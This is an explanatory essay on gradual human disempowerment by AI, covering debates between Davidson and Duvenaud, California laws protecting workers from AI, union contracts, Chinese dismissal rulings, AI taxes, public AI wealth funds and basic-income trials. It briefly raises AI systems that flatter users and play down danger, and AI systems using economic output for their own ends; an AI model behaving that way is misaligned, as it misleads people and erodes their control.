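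Some critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. Tom Davidson, who has also studied how AI could help a small group seize power, argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. Davidson therefore expects a small elite of owners, executives and officials to stay firmly in control, provided their AI is well aligned. He guesses that a scenario in which all humans lose power even with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

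Duvenaud replies that ownership is less secure than it looks. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats held the land and the political connections, and they could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing, yet most of the new wealth went to others. The owners of an economy run by machines might understand it even less, and might depend on systems and institutions with little reason to respect their property. He admits he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small share forever. The aristocrats are also an imperfect comparison, because they owned the old source of wealth and Davidson's elite would own the new one.

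A dismissed claims handler loses her influence in both accounts. The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone else keeps theirs. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an explanation of how power could become concentrated without anyone planning to seize it.

### Citizens with AI on their side

AI could also give ordinary citizens more power. An AI adviser could read a thousand-page bill overnight, explain what it would do to a particular family, and find other people with the same interest. If each adviser were loyal to its user, people could ask theirs to watch for loss of influence and help prevent it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it might not be enough.

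People can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it. Before the First World War, many of the steps countries took to stay safe made war more likely. Good advice helps each person choose what is best for herself, but those choices can still add up to a bad result for everyone.

The other reason is that governments may not let people have such advisers. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should not help build a bomb, but a government might also not let AI help its opponents organise an effective protest. Officials might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave the public with a restricted version.

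Davidson is more optimistic about cooperation. He thinks the states and companies leading in AI could reach an agreement because there are only a few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them all of the danger. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of coordination among leaders, but it doesn't address the worry about restricted advisers, because those leaders would decide what everyone else's AI may do.

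Theorists also disagree about how much rivalry between states would reduce spending on citizens. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that an arms race takes money from welfare. Another participant answered with a model in which two rival powers settle into a stable balance and still spend a lot on welfare. The effect may therefore depend on how many powers are competing.

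Davidson would also leave much of the problem for later, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and they will have better AI to help them. But by the time people understand what is happening, they may have less power to respond. Duvenaud describes a race between AI making it easier to coordinate and people losing influence. Davidson also tries to strengthen the opposing case, noting that many people might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and that those who profit from handing over control might adopt beliefs that justify it.

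### Would people fight back?

A different criticism is that the account leaves out politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Many movements in history have changed how people used a technology. People also react to what they expect, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The prospect of being replaced might therefore cause a major social conflict well before AI could replace most workers.

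There are some signs of such a reaction. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged". The link was strongest among those who value their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for pay. Jacobs also cites research on earlier waves of automation, in which displaced workers often turned to right-wing populist parties even where the state compensated them.

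The survey can't show whether fear of AI causes distrust, since pessimistic people may expect the worst of both AI and politicians. Angry voters also don't necessarily gain influence. If they think the system is rigged, they might force a government to protect them, or they might elect one that weakens the courts and the press that would have protected them later. Jedlička is right that the account should include opposition, but opposition makes the outcome less predictable and not necessarily better.

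### What would count as evidence

With unemployment still low, the thesis has not yet faced a real test. Several developments would help to settle it.

| Where to look | Would support the thesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Governments that live on AI taxes spend less on people's schooling and health | They spend as much as governments that live on taxes from workers |
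| Elections | Voters repeatedly choose limits on automation and never get them | Voters win limits that the big AI companies oppose |
| Places that lose most of their jobs | They lose public services faster than similar places with work | They keep their services or gain new ones |
| Decisions handed to AI | Nobody can take them back, even when most people want to | Governments and firms do take some back |

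None of these signs would be conclusive alone. A government might cut school spending because it had fewer children to teach, for example.

Figures on how much people use AI are even harder to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily lose any power, and many would welcome the help. It suggests also interviewing people who use AI in each field. The same problem affects *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Duvenaud said in 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They would have to define what it means for a group to want something, then work out whether the group would have got it under other circumstances.

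*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It argues that workers will probably compete with people who use AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's staff publish ten times as many articles by letting AI choose the angle. They might drive slower rivals out of business, and the news would then reflect the AI's judgement more than any journalist's, even though every article had a human author. So people could lose influence while employment figures still looked good.

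*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale for human influence over civilisation, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The scale is a conceptual shorthand, not a measurement, and it ignores how influence is divided among people, so a world run by a hundred AI owners might score high. More usefully, the paper distinguishes low influence from permanent loss, where people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. By that standard, a country that had handed most decisions to AI but could still take them back would be in danger, but its loss would not yet be permanent.

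Duvenaud is also working on a way to test forecasts. He and several others, including Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, are training a language model only on text from before 1930. They can then check how well it predicts the headlines of 1940, and apply the methods that work best to a model trained on current text. But information about later events keeps getting into the old text, and a method that works for the 1930s may fail in a period of much faster change.

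### Jobs that carry power

If work protects people's influence, some jobs protect it much more than others. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles suggests asking which jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure people should keep so that humanity as a whole stays in control. How to support people who lose their jobs is a separate question, because an income from the state doesn't necessarily give them power.

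Soldiers are probably the clearest example. Someone who wants to overthrow a government today has to persuade many officers and troops, any of whom might refuse. If robots did the fighting, Duvenaud warns, a few people with administrator access could be enough. Human soldiers could still refuse, though they might cost more and fight less well than robots.

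## What do laws and union contracts that protect jobs from AI achieve?

Most recent laws meant to protect workers from AI require employers to explain a job loss or have a person approve it, but few stop employers from replacing people. Rules protect jobs better when they reserve a role for people or make replacing them expensive. That expense usually comes from union contracts or general dismissal law.

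California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several such laws on 30 September 2026, and they show the differences well. Unions had pressed him to sign eight AI bills, but he signed only some of them. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that the unions had warned him his choice would affect their support if he ran for president.

| What the rule requires | Examples | Effect on control | Effect on jobs |
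|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 951 on layoff notices | Almost none | Gives workers and officials information |
| A human decision | SB 947 on discipline and dismissal | Keeps a person involved in decisions about staff | Prevents some mistaken dismissals |
| A human in the role | AB 2148 and SB 928 on teaching, AB 1979 on medicine | Strong if the person has time and authority | Keeps the role human, but not the number of posts |
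| Bargaining, retraining or severance | Union contracts, Chinese dismissal law | Depends on the terms | Protects people who already have jobs |

### Dismissal by software

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, deals with employers that let software decide whom to discipline or fire. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, was worried about "bossware", staff-management software that has led employers to fire people by mistake. The act covers systems that use AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. It excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

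CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, using evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the system's output if it can't corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets written notice that the decision was based mainly on software and checked by a person, and can ask for a description of the data used.

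The civil penalty is $500 per violation, about two days' pay for someone who earns $60,000 a year. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek a court order, punitive damages and legal fees. Once they show that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system. This is useful because a dismissed worker can rarely see how the employer used the software.

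Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages themselves and get a copy of their last twelve months of data. They also applied to workers in general and covered "deactivation", which usually means cutting off a gig worker's access to an app. The final rules on dismissal apply to employees, so they probably don't cover couriers and drivers who are contractors.

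The act has two main exceptions. A union contract can waive the act if it does so explicitly and has its own protection against management by algorithm. The act also exempts systems that employers need to meet federal requirements for developing aircraft or for defence, space and security work.

This bill was the second attempt. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader one, SB 7, which also covered pay, hiring and promotion. Cardman (2025), in *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws*, quotes his objection that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) noted that the new bill required only notice after the event.

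Suppose the claims office uses software to rank its handlers by claims settled per hour, and one handler comes last because she spends her afternoons visiting flooded houses. Under SB 947, someone has to look into her case before the insurer fires her. But the act doesn't cover a decision by the directors to replace fifty-five handlers with AI agents, because people made that decision. It would probably apply only if software then chose which handlers to lay off.

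### Layoff notices that mention AI

SB 951 adds to an older California law on mass layoffs, which applies to sites that have employed at least 75 people within the past year. The employer must give 60 days' written notice before it lays off 50 or more people there within 30 days, closes the site, or moves it 100 miles or more away. The notice goes to the affected staff, the state's Employment Development Department and local officials.

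If AI or other automation is the sole or a substantial cause of a layoff, the employer will have to write "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. The notice must also list the number, occupations and locations of the jobs being cut, the functions the technology will take over, and the type of system. The department will publish a quarterly statewide summary. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) lists exceptions, including seasonal work, some film, broadcasting and construction projects, and layoffs forced by a physical calamity or war. An employer that fails to give notice faces a penalty of up to $500 a day.

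The act's start date is not quite clear. Giella gives July 2027, but the text of SB 951 does not contain that date, and California laws that don't specify a start date normally take effect on 1 January. Giella's date may be that of SB 947, which starts in July 2027.

The act gives dismissed workers no extra time or money, because the 60 days' notice was already law. It doesn't require retraining either. The notice must include information about food assistance and contact details for the local workforce board, which helps people find jobs and training, but the employer can decline to arrange any services. Many layoffs are too small to require a notice. The sixty-person claims office could dismiss everyone without sending one. An insurer with 300 staff could dismiss 45 people in January and another 45 in March and stay under the limit both times.

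The bill was originally much stronger. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the first version required 90 days' notice of any technological displacement that affected 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. In the claims office 25% is fifteen people, so that version would probably have applied. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a later version still gave displaced workers the first chance to bid for other jobs with the same employer, and barred the employer from discharging them without good cause during the notice period. Those were the provisions that could have kept someone in work, and all of them were later removed.

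Legislators also dropped a requirement that employers tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final act instead calls for a single report on the subject from the Employment Development Department by January 2028. The omission is serious because slower hiring seems to have harmed young workers more than layoffs have so far.

The case for disclosure is that policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote. None of New York's notices cited AI in the first year, which suggests that disclosure rules may not supply that data. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames vague rules, saying that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

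California asks employers for more detail than a checkbox provides, but they still judge whether AI was a substantial cause. A company that tells investors it is replacing staff with AI but leaves AI out of its notice would at least create evidence against itself. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026 as part of a wider act that also requires employers to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed a bill under which the Department of Labor would receive reports of layoffs linked to AI from both companies and federal agencies. Because the bill would cover the whole country, the figures would be easier to compare.

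The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both SB 947 and SB 951, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the laws showed the country "how we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work" (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). The Chamber's objection was stronger against the early drafts. An employer that already has to send a layoff notice can add the AI details in an afternoon. Under SB 947, if a personnel manager who costs $60 an hour spends two hours corroborating each dismissal, a firm that dismisses a hundred people a year on software's advice pays $12,000 a year.

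### Work that only people may do

Some California laws go further and require a human in the job. AB 2148, which Newsom signed in June 2026, makes clear that from 1 January 2027 staff and contractors in public schools must be natural persons. According to EdSource (2026), the bill first proposed much more, including a ban on forcing staff to use education technology. Legislators cut it back over concerns about how schools would carry it out. The Small School Districts Association had complained of "sweeping restrictions that undermine local control", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

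SB 928, Senator Sabrina Cervantes' bill, does the same for California State University. Every faculty member must be a person, and so must the instructor of record, who is formally responsible for a course. The California Faculty Association, a union with 29,000 members, sponsored the bill along with the labour federation. *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced* mentions two earlier laws, from 2024 and 2025, that protect community college teaching posts in the same way.

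The California Federation of Teachers supported AB 2148, arguing that AI "always will fall far short" of a trained teacher. If that is right, schools that care about results would have little reason to replace teachers, and the law would matter mainly where money is short. If the Federation is wrong, the law would matter far more, but it would also keep pupils from some of the benefits of AI teaching.

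These laws protect a role but not the number of people who hold it. California Legislature's *SB 928* (2026) states that staff may still use AI tools. Suppose a university teaches 1,200 students in forty classes of thirty, each with its own instructor. If AI did the marking and answered most questions, ten instructors could teach 120 students each. The university could cut thirty posts and still comply, because every instructor of record would be human. A limit on class sizes would protect more jobs.

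AB 1979 applies the idea to medicine by barring AI from independently performing any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional. Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must also take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can use their own judgement when software informs a patient's care (CalMatters). The Utah pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne would probably be illegal under AB 1979. Licensing boards enforce the rules and can seek injunctions, according to the legislation tracker GovBuddy.

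A clinic might try to get round such a rule by having an unlicensed assistant follow an AI's instructions. By August, the bill also barred clinics from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence (Medical Board of California, 2026). This part may protect jobs more than the rest of the bill, because it stops employers from replacing licensed professionals with lower-paid staff who use AI.

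Health workers' organizations disagreed over AB 1979, so the dispute was not only between workers and employers. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, but the doctors' association opposed an early version, as did hospitals, health plans and the Chamber of Commerce, according to another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The hospital association became neutral after amendments (California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*).

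Lawyers got a similar rule in the same week. They may use AI but may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgement. Like doctors, lawyers already needed a licence, so the state could protect their role by adding a sentence to existing law. These laws have no such licence requirement for claims handlers or designers.

### What unions have won by bargaining

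A contract can cover details that would be hard to define in a statute. Hollywood's screenwriters ended a 148-day strike in 2023 with an agreement covering AI, streaming income and minimum staffing on shows (The Nation's *The WGA Wins Its Strike, but California Workers Face Uncertainty*). Studios may not count an AI's output as a writer's literary material, so they can't use a chatbot's draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. They can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was produced by AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

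The AI clauses protect control and pay, but they don't stop a studio from hiring one writer instead of six and letting her use AI to keep up. The staffing minimum protects jobs by preventing this on shows that have a writers' room.

Actors won different terms in the same year, because a studio can replace an actor with a digital replica. The studio needs the actor's consent to make the replica and has to pay to use it. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their next contract, which lasts six years, bans fully automated equipment at the ports but allows other new machinery on agreed conditions.

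All these terms depend on the unions' leverage. Studios settled with the writers because they couldn't make new shows without scripts, and ports settled because ships had nowhere else to unload. If a studio could one day produce acceptable scripts with a handful of staff, a strike would cost it much less, and the writers would have less leverage when their contract came up for renewal, as it does every few years. The dockworkers' position may last longer, since automating a port requires equipment that takes years to build. Most American workers have no union, so they depend on whatever protection the laws provide.

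The waiver in SB 947 gives unions a little more to bargain with. An employer that wants an exemption from the state's rules on automated dismissal has to offer its union another kind of protection, and the union can refuse.

### When AI is not a lawful reason to dismiss someone

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, including to replace them with a cheaper machine. In China, an employer needs a lawful ground for dismissal. One such ground is a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based, if the change makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms.

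In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published an arbitration case that tested whether AI counts as such a change. A company had employed a man surnamed Liu to collect map data, then switched to automated collection and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event such as a natural disaster. They said the company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or move him to another post.

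The ruling allows automation but makes it more expensive to dismiss the people who did the work. Severance in China is usually one month's pay per year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. If an insurer unlawfully dismissed fifty-five claims handlers who had each worked for ten years at the equivalent of $5,000 a month, it would owe each of them twenty months' pay, or $5.5 million in total. It would save $275,000 a month in wages, so it would recover the money in twenty months if the AI cost nothing to run. An employer that expects to use the AI for years would probably pay. The handlers would receive almost two years' income, far more than any California law would give them, but they would still have to find other work.

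### Would employers hire fewer people?

An employer that can't easily dismiss people has a reason not to hire them. Suppose the insurer thinks AI has a one-in-four chance of making a new handler redundant after five years. If dismissing the handler then costs ten months' pay, or $50,000, the expected dismissal cost of each new hire is $12,500. The insurer might prefer to hire nobody and wait for better AI agents.

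Older dismissal laws provide some evidence. In the late twentieth century, courts in many American states began to let workers sue over wrongful dismissal. The economists David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler compared states that made this change with states that didn't. In states with the new protections, fewer people moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms opened. Manufacturers there also used more capital per worker and became less productive overall. But employment grew strongly after the change, which the theory does not predict, and the economists called their findings tentative.

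In 1990 Italy made unfair dismissal more expensive for firms with fewer than fifteen employees. Kugler and Giovanni Pica found that these firms then hired fewer workers and lost fewer, relative to larger firms. Protection therefore seems to help people who have jobs and make it somewhat harder for others to get one, while its effect on total employment is less certain. With AI, the people looking for jobs are often young, and young people are already having trouble finding work.

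The American finding about capital is especially worrying with AI. If protection makes workers expensive to dismiss, firms may buy machines sooner, and today's machines are much better at office work than anything a manufacturer could buy in the 1980s.

This evidence applies more to rules like China's. It has little bearing on SB 947 and SB 951, which cost employers so little that any effect on hiring should be tiny. Laws that reserve a role for people should instead increase hiring, because a school that needs more teaching has to hire a person. Taxpayers or customers then bear the cost. Subsidies for firms that hire beginners could keep protections for other workers from hurting young people's job prospects.

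### Would the work move elsewhere?

Dismissal rules constrain only firms that already employ people to do the work. A new insurer could open with five staff and settle every claim with AI agents. It would avoid the layoff reports, contract renegotiations and severance pay that an older rival would face. If it took the rival's customers, the rival's sixty claims handlers would still lose their jobs to AI. An employer could also move the work to a state or country with looser rules.

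Rules that reserve roles for people are harder to avoid, because they apply to the service whether the employer is new or old. A new clinic in California still has to use licensed professionals, and a public school can't move to another state. A regulator could write a similar rule for insurance, requiring a person to decide every refusal of a Californian customer's claim, wherever the insurer is based. That would remove new insurers' advantage over established ones, but it would raise premiums. Such rules would work best for services that people can't easily buy elsewhere, and less well for film, because a studio can make its films in another country.

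### Would the human become a formality?

An employer can comply with a rule that requires a human decision by paying someone to agree with the software. SB 947 leaves some room for this because it allows the reviewer to corroborate a decision using the same data that the software used. If the handler who visits flooded houses leaves her computer idle every afternoon and the software recommends firing her for it, a reviewer could confirm the idle time in the activity log and approve. A good reviewer would ask where she was, but the act sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to speak to her. It also leaves "primarily" undefined, so an employer might argue that software was only one factor among several.

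The act partly addresses this. Its notice names a person the employee can contact, and the employer carries the burden of proof if the case goes to court. A dismissed handler who could show that nobody asked about her afternoons would have a reasonable complaint. But she can't sue under the act herself, so it would help her only if an official took up her case.

In medicine, it is harder to ensure that professionals who disagree with the software can safely act on their own judgment. A companion bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding a system. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), it would also have stopped developers from escaping liability by blaming a health worker who failed to override a wrong output. Newsom vetoed the bill. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports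 that he objected to making the Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards beyond that office's expertise, and that his message did not discuss the liability provision.

His objection has some merit, but a medical board could have done the judging instead. Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. He thought its restrictions were too broad and invited legislators to try again.

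AB 1979 therefore gives a nurse the right to use her own judgement, and existing professional duties still support her. It helps her less when she overrides a system that her hospital has bought and wants everyone to use. She is responsible for the mistake if she is wrong, but the patient may recover if she is right, leaving her no evidence to show her manager that the override was needed. Many people in that position would learn to agree with the software, and an inspector would still think they were exercising independent judgement.

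## Could people share the gains from AI without keeping their jobs?

If AI made a country much richer, the country could probably afford to pay people who no longer earned wages. Making sure the payments continued would be harder for those people. Current proposals would also pay little compared with a salary. One of the most ambitious, a public fund proposed in the US Senate, would start by paying each American about $1,000 a year, less than a typical full-time worker earns in a week.

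The best-known idea is a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. But it only distributes money, which has to come from taxes or from something the public owns.

| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | Who decides | If AI firms move abroad | If their profits fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxes or a public fund | The legislature | The state loses some of the taxes behind it | The state cuts the payment, borrows or raises other taxes |
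| Taxes on AI use or profits | AI firms and their customers | The legislature | Profit taxes shrink, but taxes on local customers' purchases continue | Profit taxes shrink fast, sales taxes less so |
| Public fund with AI shares | Dividends and share sales | The fund's managers, under rules the legislature sets | The fund keeps its shares | The fund pays out less |
| Wide private ownership | Each person's own shares | Company boards and shareholders | Owners keep their shares | Each owner receives less |

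### Taxing AI

Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so mass job loss would cut their revenue just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing consumption instead, for as long as people still buy most of what the economy makes. In their model, a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, both at the rate:

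*t / (1 + t)*

A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to taking 20% of wages and 20% of existing wealth. As wages shrink, more of the tax falls on people with wealth. Suppose 99 people each spend $16,000 a year before tax and one owner of AI shares spends $1.6 million. A 25% tax raises $796,000. If the state divides this equally among all hundred, each gets $7,960, about twice the $4,000 that each of the 99 paid.

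AI companies have suggested taxes that target AI more directly. *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence* describes OpenAI's proposal for a "robot tax" on companies that save a lot of money by replacing workers with machines. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

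Korinek and Lockwood would rather not tax the computers and robots that firms use in production, at least at first, because firms would build fewer of them and the economy would produce less. They prefer to tax AI services that households buy, so a family would pay tax on its AI tutor but an insurer wouldn't pay it on the AI agents that handle its claims. An AI company could escape a tax on its profits by moving abroad, but the state could still tax the company's sales to local customers.

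A robot tax could also slow the replacement of workers, but this purpose conflicts with raising money. The state collects nothing if the insurer keeps its sixty handlers to avoid the tax, and raises money only if the insurer dismisses them. Korinek and Lockwood think such taxes could usefully steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but only until human labour has lost most of its value.

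Consumption taxes would also eventually fail if AI systems used a growing share of the economy's output for their own purposes, because people wouldn't be buying that output. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing stock. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. If the systems held $100 trillion in capital that grew by 10% a year, a 4% tax would raise $4 trillion in the first year, or about $12,000 per American, and the capital would still grow by about 6%. The model counts only human welfare, so it doesn't address whether the AI systems should receive anything for their own sake.

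### Public funds that own AI companies

A government could also take a share of the AI companies themselves. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would do this with a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest American AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to those with over $200 million in annual sales. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners would manage it and use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

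The $1,000 payment assumes that the fund can distribute 5% of its value each year. At that rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a month, nearly twelve times as much. Companies that are spending heavily to grow may not pay dividends. The fund would then have to sell shares to make the payments, and would own less the next year.

Sanders' office also says that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value halved, a 5% payment would fall to about $500 a person, so the public would bear part of the loss too.

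Sam Altman has proposed a slower version, described in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Companies above a certain size would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, also calls for a public wealth fund but leaves open how to pay for it. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticises its mechanisms as vague.

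President Trump also planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies, though no legal mechanism for them existed, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). In July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $125 per American and might pay each about $6 a year. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne argued for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

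The best argument for such funds is that they work like insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little, but most people still have jobs. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should become much more valuable just as wages and the taxes on them collapse. This works only if the fund owns the right companies. Competition could pass most of the gains from AI developers to the businesses that use their models, such as the insurer, so OpenAI sensibly suggests that the fund invest in both.

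However, public ownership could weaken public control. Suppose a regulator wants to delay a risky model, and the delay would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. Sanders' fund would lose $700 billion, and every voter would lose about $100 a year. His commissioners would therefore have a financial reason not to use their power to slow AI down. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for this kind of insurance against regulation.

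### What people did with free money

One large American trial of a guaranteed income was partly a response to AI. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments because Sam Altman thought people might need a basic income as AI replaced them. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) analysed the trial's effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. The trial, run with the research group OpenResearch, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with an average household income of about $29,900. A randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, and the others received $50 a month.

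The people who got $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the others and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Partners and other adults at home also cut their hours, so for every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. The recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't find better jobs, and they reported greater well-being only in the first year.

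Vivalt and colleagues call this a moderate effect. It would matter for a basic income today, because the state would have to replace some of the lost tax revenue, but it would matter much less in an economy that hardly needed human labour.

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. They found no effect on employment, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Averages like these can hide opposite changes, since men become more likely to be employed in the months after the payment, while women, especially those with young children, work slightly fewer hours.

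Jones and Marinescu think that some people work less but that others find work because everyone spends the dividend locally. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that compete with producers elsewhere. The Texas and Illinois trial could not show such an effect, because its 1,000 recipients were spread over nineteen counties.

Neither study tests a world without jobs. The dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, so nobody could live on it. The trial paid more, but recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason not to give up their careers. In both places most people could still find work, and other people's work supplied the goods they bought. If AI did nearly everything, spending the dividend in local restaurants would mostly create work for machines. Neither study could show whether a government would go on paying people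 whose labour it no longer needed.

### What work gives besides pay

Even a payment that fully replaced a wage might leave people worse off. In the early 1930s the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and were less active in clubs. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a daily structure, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

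Marienthal was also poor, so its experience doesn't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) reports an experiment that does. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid work, to roughly the same amount of cash without work, or to neither. Work improved mental well-being substantially more than cash alone, which did not improve it. Two-thirds of those given work were willing to continue for no pay. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the experiment probably overstates what a job would add for someone with friends and hobbies.

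A government could try to provide these benefits through a job guarantee, an offer of paid work to anyone who wants it. From 2020 the employment service of Lower Austria tested one in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, by offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly chose which participants would start first and compared them with those still waiting. The first group had higher incomes, more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose, but their physical health was no better.

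Those jobs existed in an economy where human work was still useful. If AI could do every task better and more cheaply, a guaranteed job would still get people out of the house and give them colleagues, but it might not make them feel needed. A former claims handler given practice claims to settle would soon notice that nobody reads them. She might feel more needed visiting lonely neighbours, if they would rather see a person than a machine. A guaranteed job also wouldn't give workers the leverage of an ordinary job, because an employer who didn't need their work would lose nothing if they went on strike.

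Korinek and Lockwood mention a theoretical reason not to tie payments to work. If people know what they get out of working, they can take the cash and get the same benefits by volunteering. Requiring work helps only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as a routine they would miss only after losing it. The fading well-being in the American trial doesn't settle whether people overlook such benefits, because most recipients kept their jobs.

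In a January essay described by Fortune (2026), Amodei suggested that very rich companies might one day keep paying employees long after those employees had stopped adding economic value. In the claims office, this would help the fifty-five handlers who had lost their work, but not a school-leaver the insurer had never hired. The company would also decide how much to pay and for how long.

### Living on what you own

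The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about a future without human work. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mainly needs the country to respect his property. Hanson argued that robots would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that people could prosper if the same laws protected them, even if the robots didn't love people or share their values.

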